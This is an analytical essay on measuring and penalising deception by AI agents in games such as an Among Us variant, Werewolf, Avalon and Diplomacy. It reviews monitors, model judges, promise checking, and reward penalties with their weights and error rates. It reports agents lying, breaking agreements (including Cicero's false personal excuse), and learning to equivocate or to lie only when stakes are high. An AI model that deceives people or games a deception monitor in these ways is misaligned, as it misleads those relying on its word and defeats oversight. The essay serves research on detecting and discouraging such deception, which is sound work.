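It is often reasonable to infer that a false statement was deliberate. One impostor claimed to have passed Eve alive in Security at around tick 12, when she was already dead, and used the sighting to argue that a killer would never have admitted to being there. Another claimed to have finished tasks in a room where the log shows it did none. Both claims are useful to the impostor and hard to explain as mistakes.

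The impostor is the same kind of model as the crew, with the same memory and the same long history to track. If crews get one spatial claim in seven wrong without trying to, impostors presumably make some honest errors too. Subtracting the crew's rate from the impostors' 22.1% would not give the share of real lies, because the two rates have different denominators, but they are close enough that a large part of the 22.1% could be mistakes. A developer could get a better estimate by counting both sides' claims under the same rules and checking which false claims helped the speaker.

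Yuan and colleagues use the near-miss figure to measure how sophisticated the lies are, and conclude from the 1.3% that the models' deception is frequent but crude. The measure covers only false and almost-true claims. However, the impostor's instructions include the advice "Mix real information with strategically omitted details." An impostor that follows this advice well, like Bo with his true remark about the Lab, produces statements that the checker marks as true. So the models' false claims were crude, but the figure does not measure how crude their deception was overall.

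*Can MLLMs Read the Room?* (2025), a benchmark built on transcripts of a Werewolf-style game, instead judges each statement against what the speaker knew. It gives Gemini 2.5 Pro the transcript together with the roles, night actions and votes. The model reconstructs what each player knew at each moment and labels every utterance true, false or neutral by that standard. The neutral label covers questions, opinions, guesses and anything else that the speaker's information cannot settle.

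The annotation rules in *Can MLLMs Read the Room?* explicitly cover outdated information. Suppose a Seer, a player who may look at another player's card, sees a Villager card, and somebody later swaps it. The Seer's report of having seen a Villager is still true under these rules. A checker that used only the final roles might mark it false.

Under this standard, Cy's repetition of the alibi in the invented game would count as neutral. Ana's statement would still count as a lie, because the benchmark describes a statement that contradicts the speaker's known reality as "an active lie".

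### How reliable the verdicts are

Yuan and colleagues had a person check the extraction and the verdict for 200 of the claims. Both were right in 199 cases. With a sample of that size, the true error rate could still be nearly 3%, but that would be good enough for most purposes.

They tested for missed claims on a much smaller sample. A person listed every claim in 20 randomly chosen utterances, 223 in all, and GPT-5.5 had found 220 of them (98.7%). This percentage is probably less precise than it would be with 223 independent claims, because claims from the same utterance are likely to be found or missed together. The 20 utterances averaged 11 claims each. In the games where GPT-5.5 played everyone, the extractor found 60.4 claims a game, and across all games it needed 9.9 calls a game, which suggests about six claims per utterance. The 20 utterances may have contained unusually many claims,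 or the person may have split them into smaller claims than the extractor normally does.

A further test gives more reason for doubt. Yuan and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.7 extract the claims instead from the 30 games that GPT-5.5 had played against itself, and kept the verdict rules the same.

| | GPT-5.5 extracts | Claude Opus 4.7 extracts |
|---|---|---|
| Claims per game | 60.4 | 71.6 |
| Crew's verifiable claims that were true | 74.9% | 71.9% |
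| Crew's spatial claims that were false | 12.4% | 21.4% |
| Impostor's verifiable claims that were false | 20.5% | 30.0% |
| Accusations with no support | 10.9% | 9.5% |

The crew's rate of false statements rises by nearly three quarters and the impostor's by nearly half, although nobody's statements changed. The paper presents the result as evidence of robustness because the figures for accusations hardly change.

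If GPT-5.5 had found 98.7% of the claims, as reported, Claude could not have found 19% more unless it was splitting sentences into smaller pieces or extracting claims that the speakers had not made. Yuan and colleagues argue that a missed claim reduces coverage without corrupting the verdicts. That is true of each individual verdict, but the measured rate of false claims will still be too low if the claims that GPT-5.5 misses are false more often than the ones it finds. Having a person check a sample of Claude's extra claims would settle which explanation is right. Until somebody does that, the 15.1% and 22.1% are better read as results for one extractor than as facts about the models.

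The averages also seem to have a problem. In games between a GPT-5.5 crew and a Claude impostor, the impostor's true and false claims add up to 100% of its verifiable claims, as they should if the other verdicts are rare. When Claude played every role, the two figures were 38.8% and 11.2%, which add up to only 50%. Near misses don't explain the missing half, because that setting had none. For wrong-room verdicts to explain it, they would have to make up half of Claude's verifiable claims in that setting and none in the other.

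More likely, the impostor made no verifiable claims in about half of the all-Claude games, and the average counts each of those games as zero. Across all nine settings, the figures add up to only 84.7%. If the same thing explains that shortfall, the impostors' rate of false claims would be about 26% rather than 22.1%.

The same problem seems to affect the crew's figures. Claude's crews told the truth in 84.4% of their verifiable claims against a GPT-5.5 impostor but only 52.0% against a Gemini one, a strange difference for reports of their own movements. Claude's low rate of false spatial claims may therefore be partly an artefact. Its low rate of ejecting liars also looks odd, because the rate was 46.7% in the all-Claude games although the crew won 90% of those games. These problems don't affect the verdicts on individual claims, but they make the ranking of the three models unreliable.

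### What the checker leaves unscored

QUACK might not score Bo's "I never saw Dee", which is probably his plainest lie. Yuan and colleagues define a sighting as a claim that the speaker saw somebody, and none of the five types covers a denial. The log contains everything needed to check a denial, so a developer could add a type for denials and a rule that searches the window for any encounter.

Other omissions are harder to fix. The extraction prompt instructs the model to skip vague claims, so "I was around the Lab area for a while" may not appear in the results, even in the count of unverifiable claims. An agent that answered every question this way would have no false statements on record. Counting the checkable claims each speaker makes would at least show when a speaker was being evasive.

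The checker also covers only meetings. Between meetings, players in QUACK can speak to anyone in the same room, so an impostor could tell an honest player a false story that the player later repeats. The engine logs those remarks, so the same pipeline could process them.

Suspicions, arguments and suggestions about how to vote are not judged true or false, because no tick in the log can show whether a statement like "Bob seems nervous" is true. Statements about what a player will do next are different, because later ticks can provide evidence for or against them.

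Enough speech remains to be useful, and checking it takes little computation. Extraction used about 11,600 tokens (the units of text that models read and write) per game, and the comparison with the log uses none. Playing the game used about 297,000 tokens.

### Giving the record to a model judge

Each type of claim needs its own rule, and writing these rules takes work. A shortcut is to give a language model both the statement and the true record and ask whether they agree. A model used as a judge in this way has a large advantage over models that read only transcripts, and it can interpret phrases such as "with me" that depend on context.

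*Bayesian Social Deduction with Graph-Informed Language Models* (Rahimirad, Gergerli and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4.1 as a judge of factual claims made in *The Resistance: Avalon*. In this game, players vote on which of them to send on a series of quests, and hidden Evil players can make a quest fail if they are among those sent. The judge received a message together with the history of teams, votes and results. Its instructions were to pick out the factual claims, ignore opinions and strategy, compare each claim with the history, and accept ambiguous claims that could reasonably fit it.

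The judge does this well in one example. Kira writes that the last round "was a fail with her in", meaning Jane. The history lists only Paul and Sam on the failed quest, so the judge flags the message. It ignores Kira's remark that Paul is a good choice.

The judge agreed with human labels on 95 of 100 messages. It wrongly flagged four and missed one. Rahimirad and colleagues give a 95% confidence interval of 90.7% to 99.3% for its accuracy, but they had tried several prompts on the same messages and kept the best. Some of its success will have come from fitting that sample, which the interval does not reflect. A second set of labelled messages would have given a fairer estimate.

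The direction of the judge's errors matters more than their number. The prompt told the judge to give speakers the benefit of the doubt, but four of its five errors in 100 messages were wrong flags. When most messages are accurate, wrong flags at that rate can be a large share of all flags. Rahimirad and colleagues applied the judge to messages from Good players, whose team role gives them no reason to lie, in 40 games for each type of agent. For their own agent, running on the largest Llama 3.1 model, the judge flagged 103 of 1,121 messages, or 9.2%. If it wrongly flagged four in every hundred messages there too, about 45 of the 103 flags would be mistakes.

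A judge that makes too many errors to justify accusing one speaker can still be good enough to compare two agents. The judge flagged 20.1% of messages from an agent that ran on the full-size DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason at length, and 32.6% from one that ran on its smallest version. The judge's errors alone are unlikely to explain a gap that large, unless one agent's style causes many more errors than the other's.

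*Easy to Catch a Liar, Hard to Clear an Honest One* (Nik Khah, 2026) isolates this kind of error in a much simpler game. A player chooses between two options, one of which pays a point each round, and a reporter announces the result. For the first four rounds, option M pays and the reports are accurate. From round 5, the reports may reverse, so that M appears to pay nothing. If they do, either the payouts have swapped and the reporter is honest, or the payouts are unchanged and the reporter has started to announce the opposite of every result. The reports would be the same in both cases, so watching more rounds would not help tell them apart.

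Nik Khah then adds one line of verified truth, for example that round 5 paid 0 points and the reporter had said 0. Under the rules, a reporter who starts lying never stops, so comparing one report with the true payout is enough to prove whether the reporter is honest or lying. The model must answer "honest" or "lying" with one letter and no written reasoning. The test used 64 versions of the game, each in four styles of wording.

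| Model | Liars correctly identified | Honest reporter called a liar, nothing changed | Honest reporter called a liar, payouts swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 32B | 93–94% | 16% | 24% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 100% | 38% | 58% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 99.6% | 26% | 48% |

The 38% is the most striking result because in those cases the model answered that the reporter was lying, even though the reports had never reversed and the record agreed with the reporter. The same model was right every time when the prompt stated what had happened, so it had understood the question.

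Irrelevant details affected the verdicts on honest reporters. The Qwen models were 24 to 35 percentage points less accurate when the verified line concerned round 6 instead of round 5. Llama was 21 to 32 points less accurate when the later of the two answer letters stood for "honest". Neither detail changed accuracy on liars by more than about three points. In a further test, the prompt contained an explicit statement that the reporter had not started lying, followed by a record that matched the report. Llama still called the reporter a liar 29% of the time.

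Nik Khah had set rules in advance for discarding results where a model might not have understood the prompt. Applied strictly, these rules exclude three of the four figures for the two larger models, leaving only the 38%. Both figures for Qwen2.5 32B remain. Fewer results therefore support the effect than the table suggests, and all of them come from open models released in 2024. Models that can reason before answering might do much better, and newer models might do much better even without reasoning first. The study is also about a reporter of game results, not players defending themselves in a meeting.

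Still, suppose that one speaker in five is lying and that a monitor has the error rates of Qwen2.5 72B when nothing has changed. Out of 100 speakers, it would catch all 20 liars but also accuse about 30 of the 80 honest ones. Most of its accusations would be wrong, and in training each wrong one would take points from an agent for telling the truth. A test set made up mostly of lies would hide this problem, so anyone validating a monitor needs to include plenty of true statements and report the error rate on those separately.

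Code has no such tendency, since checking whether 0 equals 0 gives the same answer in round 5 as in round 6. This is a good reason to use a language model only for extraction where rules can do the rest, as QUACK does. QUACK's results still change with the extractor, but a person can catch a wrong extraction by comparing the claim with the original sentence. For claims that no rule covers, a judge's flag is a reasonable way to choose which sentences a person should read, but it is weak grounds for a penalty by itself.

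## Promises and announced plans

Bo's promise to stay with Ana next round is about ticks the engine has not computed yet, so a monitor that must give a verdict during the meeting can only return "unverifiable". After that round, the monitor can compare the promise with what Bo did.

Whether Bo kept his promise does not settle whether he lied, because a promise also tells listeners what the speaker intends when making it. Bo lies if he already plans to leave Ana, even if he ends up staying. If he means to stay but later changes his mind, or something happens that gives him a reason to leave, he breaks the promise without having lied. Whenever he leaves, the log shows the same mismatch between his promise and his action, whatever he intended when he made the promise.

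### Testing Bo's promise

Suppose the crew fails to eject Bo, and the next round runs from tick 6 to tick 10. To test the promise, the monitor needs a record of the speaker, the promised action, the ticks it covers and any condition attached. "Stay with Ana" presumably means being in the same room as her at every tick, with some allowance for walking a step behind. If the engine scatters the players after a meeting, as QUACK's does, the rule also has to allow Bo time to reach her.

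| What happens in ticks 6 to 10 | Verdict | What it suggests about Bo's intention at tick 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Bo leaves Ana at tick 6 and kills Fay at tick 7 | Broken | He probably never meant to stay |
| Bo stays until tick 8, sees Eli pass alone and follows him | Broken | He may have changed his mind |
| At tick 7 Ana accuses Bo and tells him to keep away, and he does | Broken | He may have meant to stay |
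| Bo stays with Ana and kills her at tick 10 | Kept | He may have wanted to get her alone |
| The crew ejects Bo before tick 6 | Untestable | Nothing |

Code can fill in the second column, but the third requires judgement. The log provides some evidence: how soon Bo broke the promise, what he observed in between, and whether he gained from being believed. The break is most suspicious if it came early, followed no new observation, and clearly benefited him. Even then, Bo might have changed his mind without seeing anything new, which would leave no trace in the log.

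### From a message to an order

*Diplomacy* suits this kind of test better than *Among Us*. Seven players each control a European power and try to capture 18 of the 34 supply centres. Each turn, they negotiate privately in pairs and then submit their orders simultaneously. A player therefore has to trust an ally's word before seeing the ally's move, and the engine records every order.

Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, built a program that compares messages with orders. A parser first translates each message into Abstract Meaning Representation, a notation for who does what to what. In their example, England suggests that Germany move its fleet from the Skagerrak to Sweden, and Germany agrees. The program counts agreeing to a proposal as promising it, so it records the order "F SKA - SWE" as a German commitment. If a is the promised order and A is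 the set of orders that the player finally submits, then

broken(a, A) = 1 if a ∉ A, and 0 otherwise.

The rule is simple, but extracting an announced move from ordinary conversation is difficult. Annotators found no intended move in 4,412 of 8,878 utterances. Only 598 contained all the information needed to write an order, because players leave out what the other person can see on the map. The best parser scored 66.6 out of 100 for overlap with the human annotations.

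Conditional promises also cause errors. In one exchange, Turkey asked Italy to retreat from Serbia to Budapest, and Italy agreed to if its unit was dislodged. The parser turned this into a promise to move to Serbia, and the program then accused Italy of breaking it.

The rule also treats a stated plan the same as a promise. But "I think I will move to Warsaw" commits a player to less than "I promise not to interfere", so a listener who relies on the plan has less reason to complain if the player does something else.

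### Cicero's planned moves

Meta's program Cicero played *Diplomacy* against people online in 2022. Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, combined a language model with a separate planning module. By Meta's account, Cicero worked in four steps:

1. It predicted what every player would do, given the board and the conversation so far.
2. It refined the prediction by planning, and chose an "intent", a set of moves for itself and for the player it was talking to.
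3. It generated several candidate messages from the board, the conversation and the intents.
4. It filtered out messages that were nonsensical, inconsistent with the intents or strategically poor.

Unlike Bo, Cicero was designed to form a machine-readable plan before writing a message and to use that plan in writing it. Anyone with the saved intents can check whether a promise matched the plan when Cicero sent it, without relying on Cicero's own explanation.

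However, The Decoder reported that Cicero recomputed its intents whenever it sent or received a message, and played the latest version at the end of the turn. Suppose Cicero, playing Germany, plans to move to Sweden and tells England so. A message from Russia then makes an attack on Norway look better. Cicero attacks, and England has relied on a statement that was accurate when Cicero sent it. The four steps did not require Cicero to warn England of the change, and the filter for strategic value discouraged such a warning.

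The research team, answering questions online as MetaAI_Official, accepted that Cicero did not always follow through, "because it may change its mind", but denied that it lied intentionally. The survey *AI Deception* (2023) sets a stricter standard, under which an honest player must also keep its commitments. In one of its examples, Cicero, playing Austria, attacked Russia, played by a human, after the two had agreed not to attack each other.

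The team's defence that Cicero did not lie is plausible, and the example does not refute it. Refuting it would require showing that Cicero's intents already included the attack when it made the agreement. But the survey is right that other players could not rely on Cicero's word, because the partner loses Norway even if Cicero changed its plan after agreeing.

A second example in the survey is harder to defend because a change of plan cannot explain it. Cicero went offline for ten minutes, and when a player asked where it had been, it gave an excuse involving a girlfriend. Cicero's intents covered only moves on the board, so they could not stop it from making false claims about a personal life.

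### What people and Cicero did with their promises

Wongkamjan and colleagues then ran 24 games that mixed people with copies of Cicero. Each game had two to four people, who knew that at least one opponent was a program. The people marked every message they sent as true, neutral or a lie, and every message they received as true or a lie. Cicero won 20 of the games. Each percentage in the table is a share of the messages in its row.

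| Sender and receiver | Messages | Receiver thought it a lie | Sender marked it a lie | Program found a broken promise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person to person | 2,276 | 162 (7.1%) | 45 (2.0%) | 35 (1.5%) |
| Person to Cicero | 5,151 | – | 273 (5.3%) | 63 (1.2%) |
| Cicero to person | 6,960 | 1,005 (14.4%) | – | 53 (0.8%) |
| Cicero to Cicero | 13,319 | – | – | 77 (0.6%) |

People suspected Cicero's messages twice as often as one another's, although the program found that Cicero broke fewer promises. Their suspicions were also little better than chance at identifying lies. Receivers spotted five of the 45 lies that people told one another, while someone who called 7.1% of messages lies at random would have spotted about three. The players' distrust of Cicero may have had little to do with its promises, since they became fairly good at telling which opponents were programs.

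The finding that people broke more promises than Cicero is less certain than it appears from the counts. Wongkamjan and colleagues compared the program with expert labels on 4,792 messages. The program flagged 39 as broken promises, and the experts agreed with 20 (a precision of 0.51). It found 20 of the 28 they identified (a recall of 0.71). The 19 wrong flags amount to 0.4% of the honest messages in the sample. Cicero's rate towards people is 0.8%, so about half of it could be parsing errors. The comparison holds only if the parser makes such errors about equally often on messages from people and from Cicero. It also counts broken promises per message rather than per promise, which lowers the rate for a player who sends many messages but makes few promises.

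A smaller comparison in the paper's appendix bears more directly on how broken promises relate to lies. Experts labelled 1,611 messages sent by people and judged 16 deceptive. The senders had marked only three of those 16 as lies. One sender, playing France, agreed to Germany's request to keep Burgundy clear, marked the answer as true, and then moved into Burgundy. Another, playing England, said that an army was holding London, marked that as true, and ordered the army to Edinburgh.

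Some of these players may have changed their minds between the message and the order, which would produce exactly this pattern. Others may have mislabelled their messages, but it would be strange for a player willing to admit to other lies to hide these. The check on orders also missed most of the lies in this comparison. Senders had marked 75 messages as lies, and the experts picked out three of them. People often lied about alliances and loyalties, which don't correspond to any particular order.

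An older, larger collection shows the same thing. It contains 12 games between people, with 17,289 messages, 842 of which the senders marked as lies. *Should I Trust You?* (Wongkamjan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) sorts those lies by type and classes 286 of them, about a third, as deceptive moves. Another 79 were feigned loyalty, false excuses or withheld information, and most of the rest were classed as "other". A perfect check of promised orders would therefore miss most of what these players considered lying.

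Lies cannot be detected reliably from the messages alone. *LLMs are Superior Feedback Providers* (Banerjee, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) used 915 messages from one of the 12 games. The human receivers scored an F1 of 0.247 at spotting lies (F1 combines precision and recall, and 1 is perfect). A classifier trained on such conversations reached 0.318. GPT-4 came close to that after revising its first guesses using feedback from another model call. These runs date from 2023, and current models may do better.

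### Flagging a promise before anybody breaks it

A player who receives a proposal wants to know whether to believe it before submitting orders, which is before the log records the proposer's moves. The detector in *Should I Trust You?* estimates whether an offer is too good to be true. It uses Cicero's value function, u, which estimates how well a player will do after a given combination of moves.

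Suppose player j proposes that player i make the move âᵢ and promises to make the move âⱼ in return. Without the proposal, i would have played aᵢ. If j betrays i, j will play aⱼ instead. The detector computes three quantities:

- Bait = uᵢ(âᵢ, âⱼ) − uᵢ(aᵢ, âⱼ), what i gains by accepting if j keeps the promise;
- Switch = uᵢ(âᵢ, âⱼ) − uᵢ(âᵢ, aⱼ), what i loses if j breaks it;
- Edge = uⱼ(âᵢ, aⱼ) − uⱼ(aᵢ, aⱼ), what a treacherous j gains from i's acceptance.

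A small neural network takes these numbers and a numerical summary of the message's text, and classifies the message as a lie or not. Wongkamjan and colleagues tested it on 1,000 messages, including 80 lies, from the collection of human games.

| Method | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual detector | 0.950 | 0.238 |
| Same, with hand-corrected parsing | 0.960 | 0.300 |
| Earlier classifier trained on the conversations | 0.263 | 0.171 |
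| Llama 3.1 8B, asked whether the message is deceptive | 0.095 | 0.551 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, counting mismatches with Cicero's predicted orders | 0.147 | 0.065 |

The detector flagged 20 messages, and 19 of them were lies. That is impressive, though with only 20 flags the true precision could be as low as 75%. It missed 61 of the 80 lies, and 41 of those contained no move for the parser to extract. The paper's stated aim is to maximise recall, which the detector doesn't do.

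The language-model baseline is weak. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, labelled 45.5% of the messages as lies when asked directly, and its precision was barely better than the 8% that random flagging would achieve. This is a fair reason to distrust that model, but it is little evidence of how a much larger one would perform with the same information.

The detector's precision fell to 0.727 on a second dataset, of games that included Cicero. That figure measures something different, because nobody had recorded which messages the senders considered lies. Reviewers compared the promises with the final orders, so flagging a sincere promise would have counted as correct if the player later changed plans and broke it.

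The detector's one mistake on the first dataset was to flag a promise that Germany kept. Germany had promised Russia not to interfere with a manoeuvre, and would have gained in the short term by breaking its word. The detector therefore responds partly to temptation. This is useful for warning Russia that its ally is tempted, but penalising Germany for it would be perverse, because a developer wants to encourage players who resist temptation. Once the orders are submitted, though, the same quantities can help with the harder column of Bo's table. If he broke a promise and Edge was large, he had a motive for making it insincerely.

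### Recording the plan before the promise

In *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran six standard games from economics with groups of five agents, using GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Llama 4 Maverick. In every round, each agent first privately stated the action it planned to take. The agents then announced their actions publicly, one after another. Finally, each agent saw all the announcements and privately chose what to do. When all five agents used the same model, each game had 20 trials of ten rounds, or 1,000 decisions.

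In the diner's dilemma, five people agree to split a restaurant bill equally. An expensive dish is worth 10 to the person eating it and costs 8, while a cheap one is worth 5 and costs 2. If everyone orders the cheap dish, each ends up with 5 − 2 = 3. One person who switches to the expensive dish gets 10 − 16/5 = 6.8 and leaves the others with 1.8 each. A diner can therefore profit by announcing "cheap" and ordering "expensive" if the others believe the announcement.

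An agent breaks its announcement if its action differs from it. The deviation counts as planned if the announcement already differed from the private plan. Some of the results, as percentages of decisions:

| Game and model | Plan, announcement and action agree | Announcement differs from plan, but agent keeps it | Unplanned deviation | Planned deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diner's dilemma, GPT-5.2 | 3.3 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 96.6 |
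| Diner's dilemma, Claude Opus 4.6 | 73.3 | 0.0 | 0.5 | 26.2 |
| El Farol bar (worth visiting only if under half go), Claude Opus 4.6 | 41.4 | 22.0 | 9.6 | 27.0 |
| Volunteer's dilemma (one player must bear a cost or all lose), GPT-5.2 | 52.4 | 18.4 | 27.9 | 1.3 |
| Weakest link (the lowest effort sets everyone's reward), Claude Opus 4.6 | 100.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Shi and colleagues emphasise that planned deviations exceed 90% of all deviations in the settings with the most deception. Averaged over all 18 combinations of game and model, the share is about 79%. A monitor that penalised every broken announcement as a lie would therefore be wrong about the remaining fifth, even if the written plans were perfectly reliable. In the volunteer's dilemma, it would be wrong about nearly all of GPT-5.2's broken announcements.

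The second column of figures is ambiguous. Shi and colleagues describe these agents as having planned to lie but then done what they announced. But an agent that speaks third has heard two announcements since it wrote its plan. If it learns that the bar will be crowded, decides to stay at home, announces that decision and follows it, it has been honest throughout. Looking only at agents that spoke first would remove this problem.

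Agents can also keep their word without cooperating. In the diner's dilemma, Claude agents broke all of their announcements in the first round and only 6% in the second. Their average payoff stayed at about 2, which is what each agent earns when everyone orders the expensive dish. They kept ordering that dish, but now usually said beforehand that they would. A developer who penalises broken promises should expect this kind of improvement, in which agents describe their plans more honestly but don't cooperate more.

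### Whether a written plan reveals the intention

Shi and colleagues call their measure self-reported premeditation, because a written plan may not reflect the process that produced the action. The prompts give two more reasons for caution. The planning prompt has separate questions about what the agent will do and what it will say, which suggests that the two might differ. Later prompts include the agent's plan, so an agent that has written "announce cheap, order expensive" reads this again just before it orders.

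The second feature probably makes agents follow their plans more than they otherwise would, which inflates the share of planned deviations. But it also makes the plan an input to the model's decision as well as a report, somewhat like Cicero's intents. A developer could measure the plan's influence by replacing it with an honest one before the final step. If the agent then keeps its promise, the original plan was among the causes of the deviation. This test is unnecessary for Cicero because its design feeds the plan into both the messages and the orders.

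An earlier experiment by the same group shows how much the results depend on what the prompt asks for. *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on single rounds of the same six games. The prompt only told the model what it had announced and asked for an action with brief reasoning. The models departed from the announcement in 56.6% of scenarios. GPT-5.1 rated the reasoning in 20,428 of these departures for awareness of breaking a promise. For most models, the majority of the reasoning showed little or no awareness.

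Differences in design largely explain why the two studies seem to contradict each other, with one suggesting that models nearly always plan to break their word and the other that they mostly don't notice doing so. A model that has to write a plan for its announcement will mention the announcement, while one that has to justify an action briefly may leave it out, whether or not it affected the choice. The models in the single-round study also never chose their announcements, so the announcements couldn't misrepresent what they intended at the time. Those departures are broken promises only in a weak sense, and they aren't lies on the traditional definition.

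For Bo, the most useful record would be a plan saved at tick 5, before he speaks. If the plan reads "promise to stay with Ana, then go after Fay", and he does that, the monitor can justifiably call the promise a lie. If it reads "stay with Ana for an alibi" and he leaves at tick 8 after seeing Eli alone, the better explanation is a change of mind. If there is no plan, or the plan never mentions Ana, the monitor should report a broken promise without deciding whether Bo lied.

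## Adding a penalty for lying to the reward

Once a monitor can label claims, a developer can make the flagged ones cost points during training. The simplest way is to keep the game's own reward and subtract something for each flag:

R = R_task − w × n

R_task is the ordinary reward, for example +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. The variable n is the number of flagged claims, and the weight w is the penalty for each one. The agent receives no penalty for claims that the monitor finds true or unverifiable. If w is too small, the agent still does best by lying. If w is too large, an honest agent does best by keeping quiet, because monitors flag some honest claims too.

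### The range of weights that works

Suppose that a lie raises the agent's expected task reward by G, compared with saying nothing, and that the monitor flags it with probability p. On average, the lie changes the total reward by G − wp. Lying therefore stops paying when

w > G/p.

Suppose also that an honest claim raises the expected task reward by v, and that the monitor flags it with probability q. Such a flag may be the monitor's error, or it may be a correct verdict on an honest slip like Ana's. The claim changes the total reward by v − wq, so speaking honestly beats silence only while

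w < v/q.

A weight can meet both conditions only if G/p < v/q, or equivalently p/q > G/v. If a lie gains four times as much as an honest claim, the monitor has to be more than four times as likely to flag the lie as the honest claim.

In a game that pays +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, a lie that raises the impostor's chance of winning by 40 percentage points has G = 0.8, and an honest report that raises the crew's chance by ten points has v = 0.2. If the monitor catches half of all lies (p = 0.5), the weight must exceed 0.8/0.5 = 1.6 to make lying worse than silence. If it also flags 15% of honest claims, the weight must stay below 0.2/0.15 ≈ 1.33 to keep honest reports better than silence, so no weight works. If it flags only 5% of them, any weight between 1.6 and 4 works. The table gives the average change in total reward from each choice, with silence always scoring 0.

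| Weight | Lie | Honest claim, q = 0.05 | Honest claim, q = 0.15 | Best choice, q = 0.05 | Best choice, q = 0.15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.30 | +0.15 | +0.05 | Lie | Lie |
| 1.5 | +0.05 | +0.125 | −0.025 | Honest claim | Lie |
| 2 | −0.20 | +0.10 | −0.10 | Honest claim | Silence |
| 3 | −0.70 | +0.05 | −0.25 | Honest claim | Silence |
| 5 | −1.70 | −0.05 | −0.55 | Silence | Silence |

At q = 0.15, raising the weight moves the agent from lying to silence, and honesty is never its best choice. At q = 0.05, a weight of 1.5 is enough to make the honest claim the best choice, although lying still beats silence. An agent that can choose freely between a lie and an honest claim switches to the honest claim once w exceeds (G − v)/(p − q), which is 1.33 here. The limit of 1.6, above which silence beats lying, is safer because an impostor who has just killed somebody may have no truthful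 claim that helps. In either case, the monitor must satisfy p/q > G/v.

Catching more lies also widens the range of weights that work. With q still at 0.15, some weight works once the monitor catches more than 60% of lies, and at 90% the range runs from 0.89 to 1.33. In practice p and q tend to move together. A lenient judge, like the one Rahimirad and colleagues used, accuses fewer honest speakers but also misses loosely worded lies. Leniency helps only if q falls by a larger proportion than p. A high p is not enough by itself. Qwen2.5 72B caught every liar in Nik Khah's test, but it accused so many honest reporters that its p/q was only 2.6.

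The gain from lying also varies from one meeting to the next. With w = 2 and p = 0.5, a lie reduces the reward by one point on average, so it is still worthwhile if it raises the chance of winning by more than 50 percentage points. An agent trained with that weight could learn to be truthful when little depends on it and to lie at the meeting that decides the game. The largest possible gain is 2 points, from turning a certain loss into a certain win. Deterring that lie requires a weight above 4, and at that weight honest claims are no longer worth making, even when q is 0.05.

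### Who would pay the penalty

Honest mistakes could account for most of the points a penalty deducts. In Yuan and colleagues' games, 15.1% of the crew's claims about locations and sightings were false, as were 22.1% of the impostor's verifiable claims. If each of the six players makes 100 verifiable claims, the five crew members make 5 × 15.1 = 75.5 false claims and the impostor makes 22.1, so the crew makes 77% of the false claims.

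This estimate assumes that everyone makes equally many claims, and it treats the two rates as comparable although their denominators differ. Other reasonable choices give similar answers:

| Assumption | Crew's rate | Impostor's rate | Crew's share of false claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published rates, five crew members | 15.1% | 22.1% | 77% |
| Every verifiable claim not judged true | 23.2% | 37.4% | 76% |
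| Published rates, but one crew member is dead | 15.1% | 22.1% | 73% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 extracts the claims (GPT-5.5 games only) | 21.4% | 30.0% | 78% |

The share is more sensitive to how much each player talks. If the impostor made twice as many claims as each crew member, the crew's share would fall to 63%.

The impostor's penalty per claim is still about one and a half times a crew member's. The penalty therefore puts more pressure on the impostor, but the difference is small compared with the penalty on everyone else. The crew's rate is also almost exactly the q at which no weight worked in the example. Even a monitor with perfect verdicts could therefore have too high a q, because most of these flags would be correct verdicts on honest mistakes. The values of G, v and p in the example are invented, so this comparison does not show that a penalty would fail in QUACK.

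Flagging the crew's false statements has some use, because a model that loses points for misremembering has a reason to check its history more carefully before it speaks. But it can also avoid the loss by saying less, which takes less skill.

### What to penalise

A developer can reduce q by penalising only claims that contradict what the speaker observed, rather than every false claim.

The two penalties treat Cy, who repeats Bo's alibi, differently. Under a penalty on all falsehoods, Cy would lose points for trusting Bo. He would also have a reason to say "Bo says he was in the Lab" instead, which is true and tells the others where the information came from. A penalty on contradicting one's own observations would not affect Cy, but Bo could then benefit from a falsehood that another player spreads without penalty. Ana loses points under both rules, because the engine showed her when Bo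 arrived.

Many of the false claims come from the crew, so the rule about observations seems the better starting point. Questioning a copy of each flagged speaker could also spare Ana the penalty, but using that test in training would reward Bo's copy for sticking to the alibi. It is therefore safer to use the test to check a sample of flags than to make it part of the reward.

Both rules miss a large part of deception. Milkowski and Weninger found that deception in their games was mostly equivocation rather than outright lying, and an equivocal answer need not contain a false claim. Neither rule penalises Bo's true remark about the Lab either, and doing so would require measuring what his listeners came to believe.

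### How to count the flags

The formula penalises claims individually, but a developer could instead apply one penalty to any turn that contains a flag, or a penalty proportional to the share of claims that the monitor flagged. The table compares these methods for a single turn, assuming that the monitor catches every lie. In the last column, the monitor also has a 5% chance of flagging each honest claim.

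| Method | One lie, one truth | One lie, nine truths | Five lies | Ten honest claims, on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| w for each flag | w | w | 5w | 0.5w |
| w for a turn with any flag | w | w | w | 0.4w |
| w times the share flagged | 0.5w | 0.1w | w | 0.05w |

Penalising each flag means that every additional lie lowers the reward, but it also makes the expected penalty for honest speech grow with its length. The total penalty also depends on how finely the extractor divides a sentence. "I went from the Office to Storage to the Lab" could be one claim about a route or three claims about rooms. QUACK prompts its extractor to produce a single claim in such cases, which is sensible for a penalty as well. A developer should also keep the same extractor throughout training, since the number of claims depends on which model extracts them.

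Applying the penalty once per turn removes most of that dependence, but further lies in that turn then add no penalty. A low error rate per claim also becomes a high error rate per statement. If a statement contains six claims, as in QUACK, and the monitor has an independent 5% chance of wrongly flagging each honest claim, it flags 26% of honest statements. A single penalty for the whole game makes both problems worse, and it gives the training procedure no information about which sentence triggered it.

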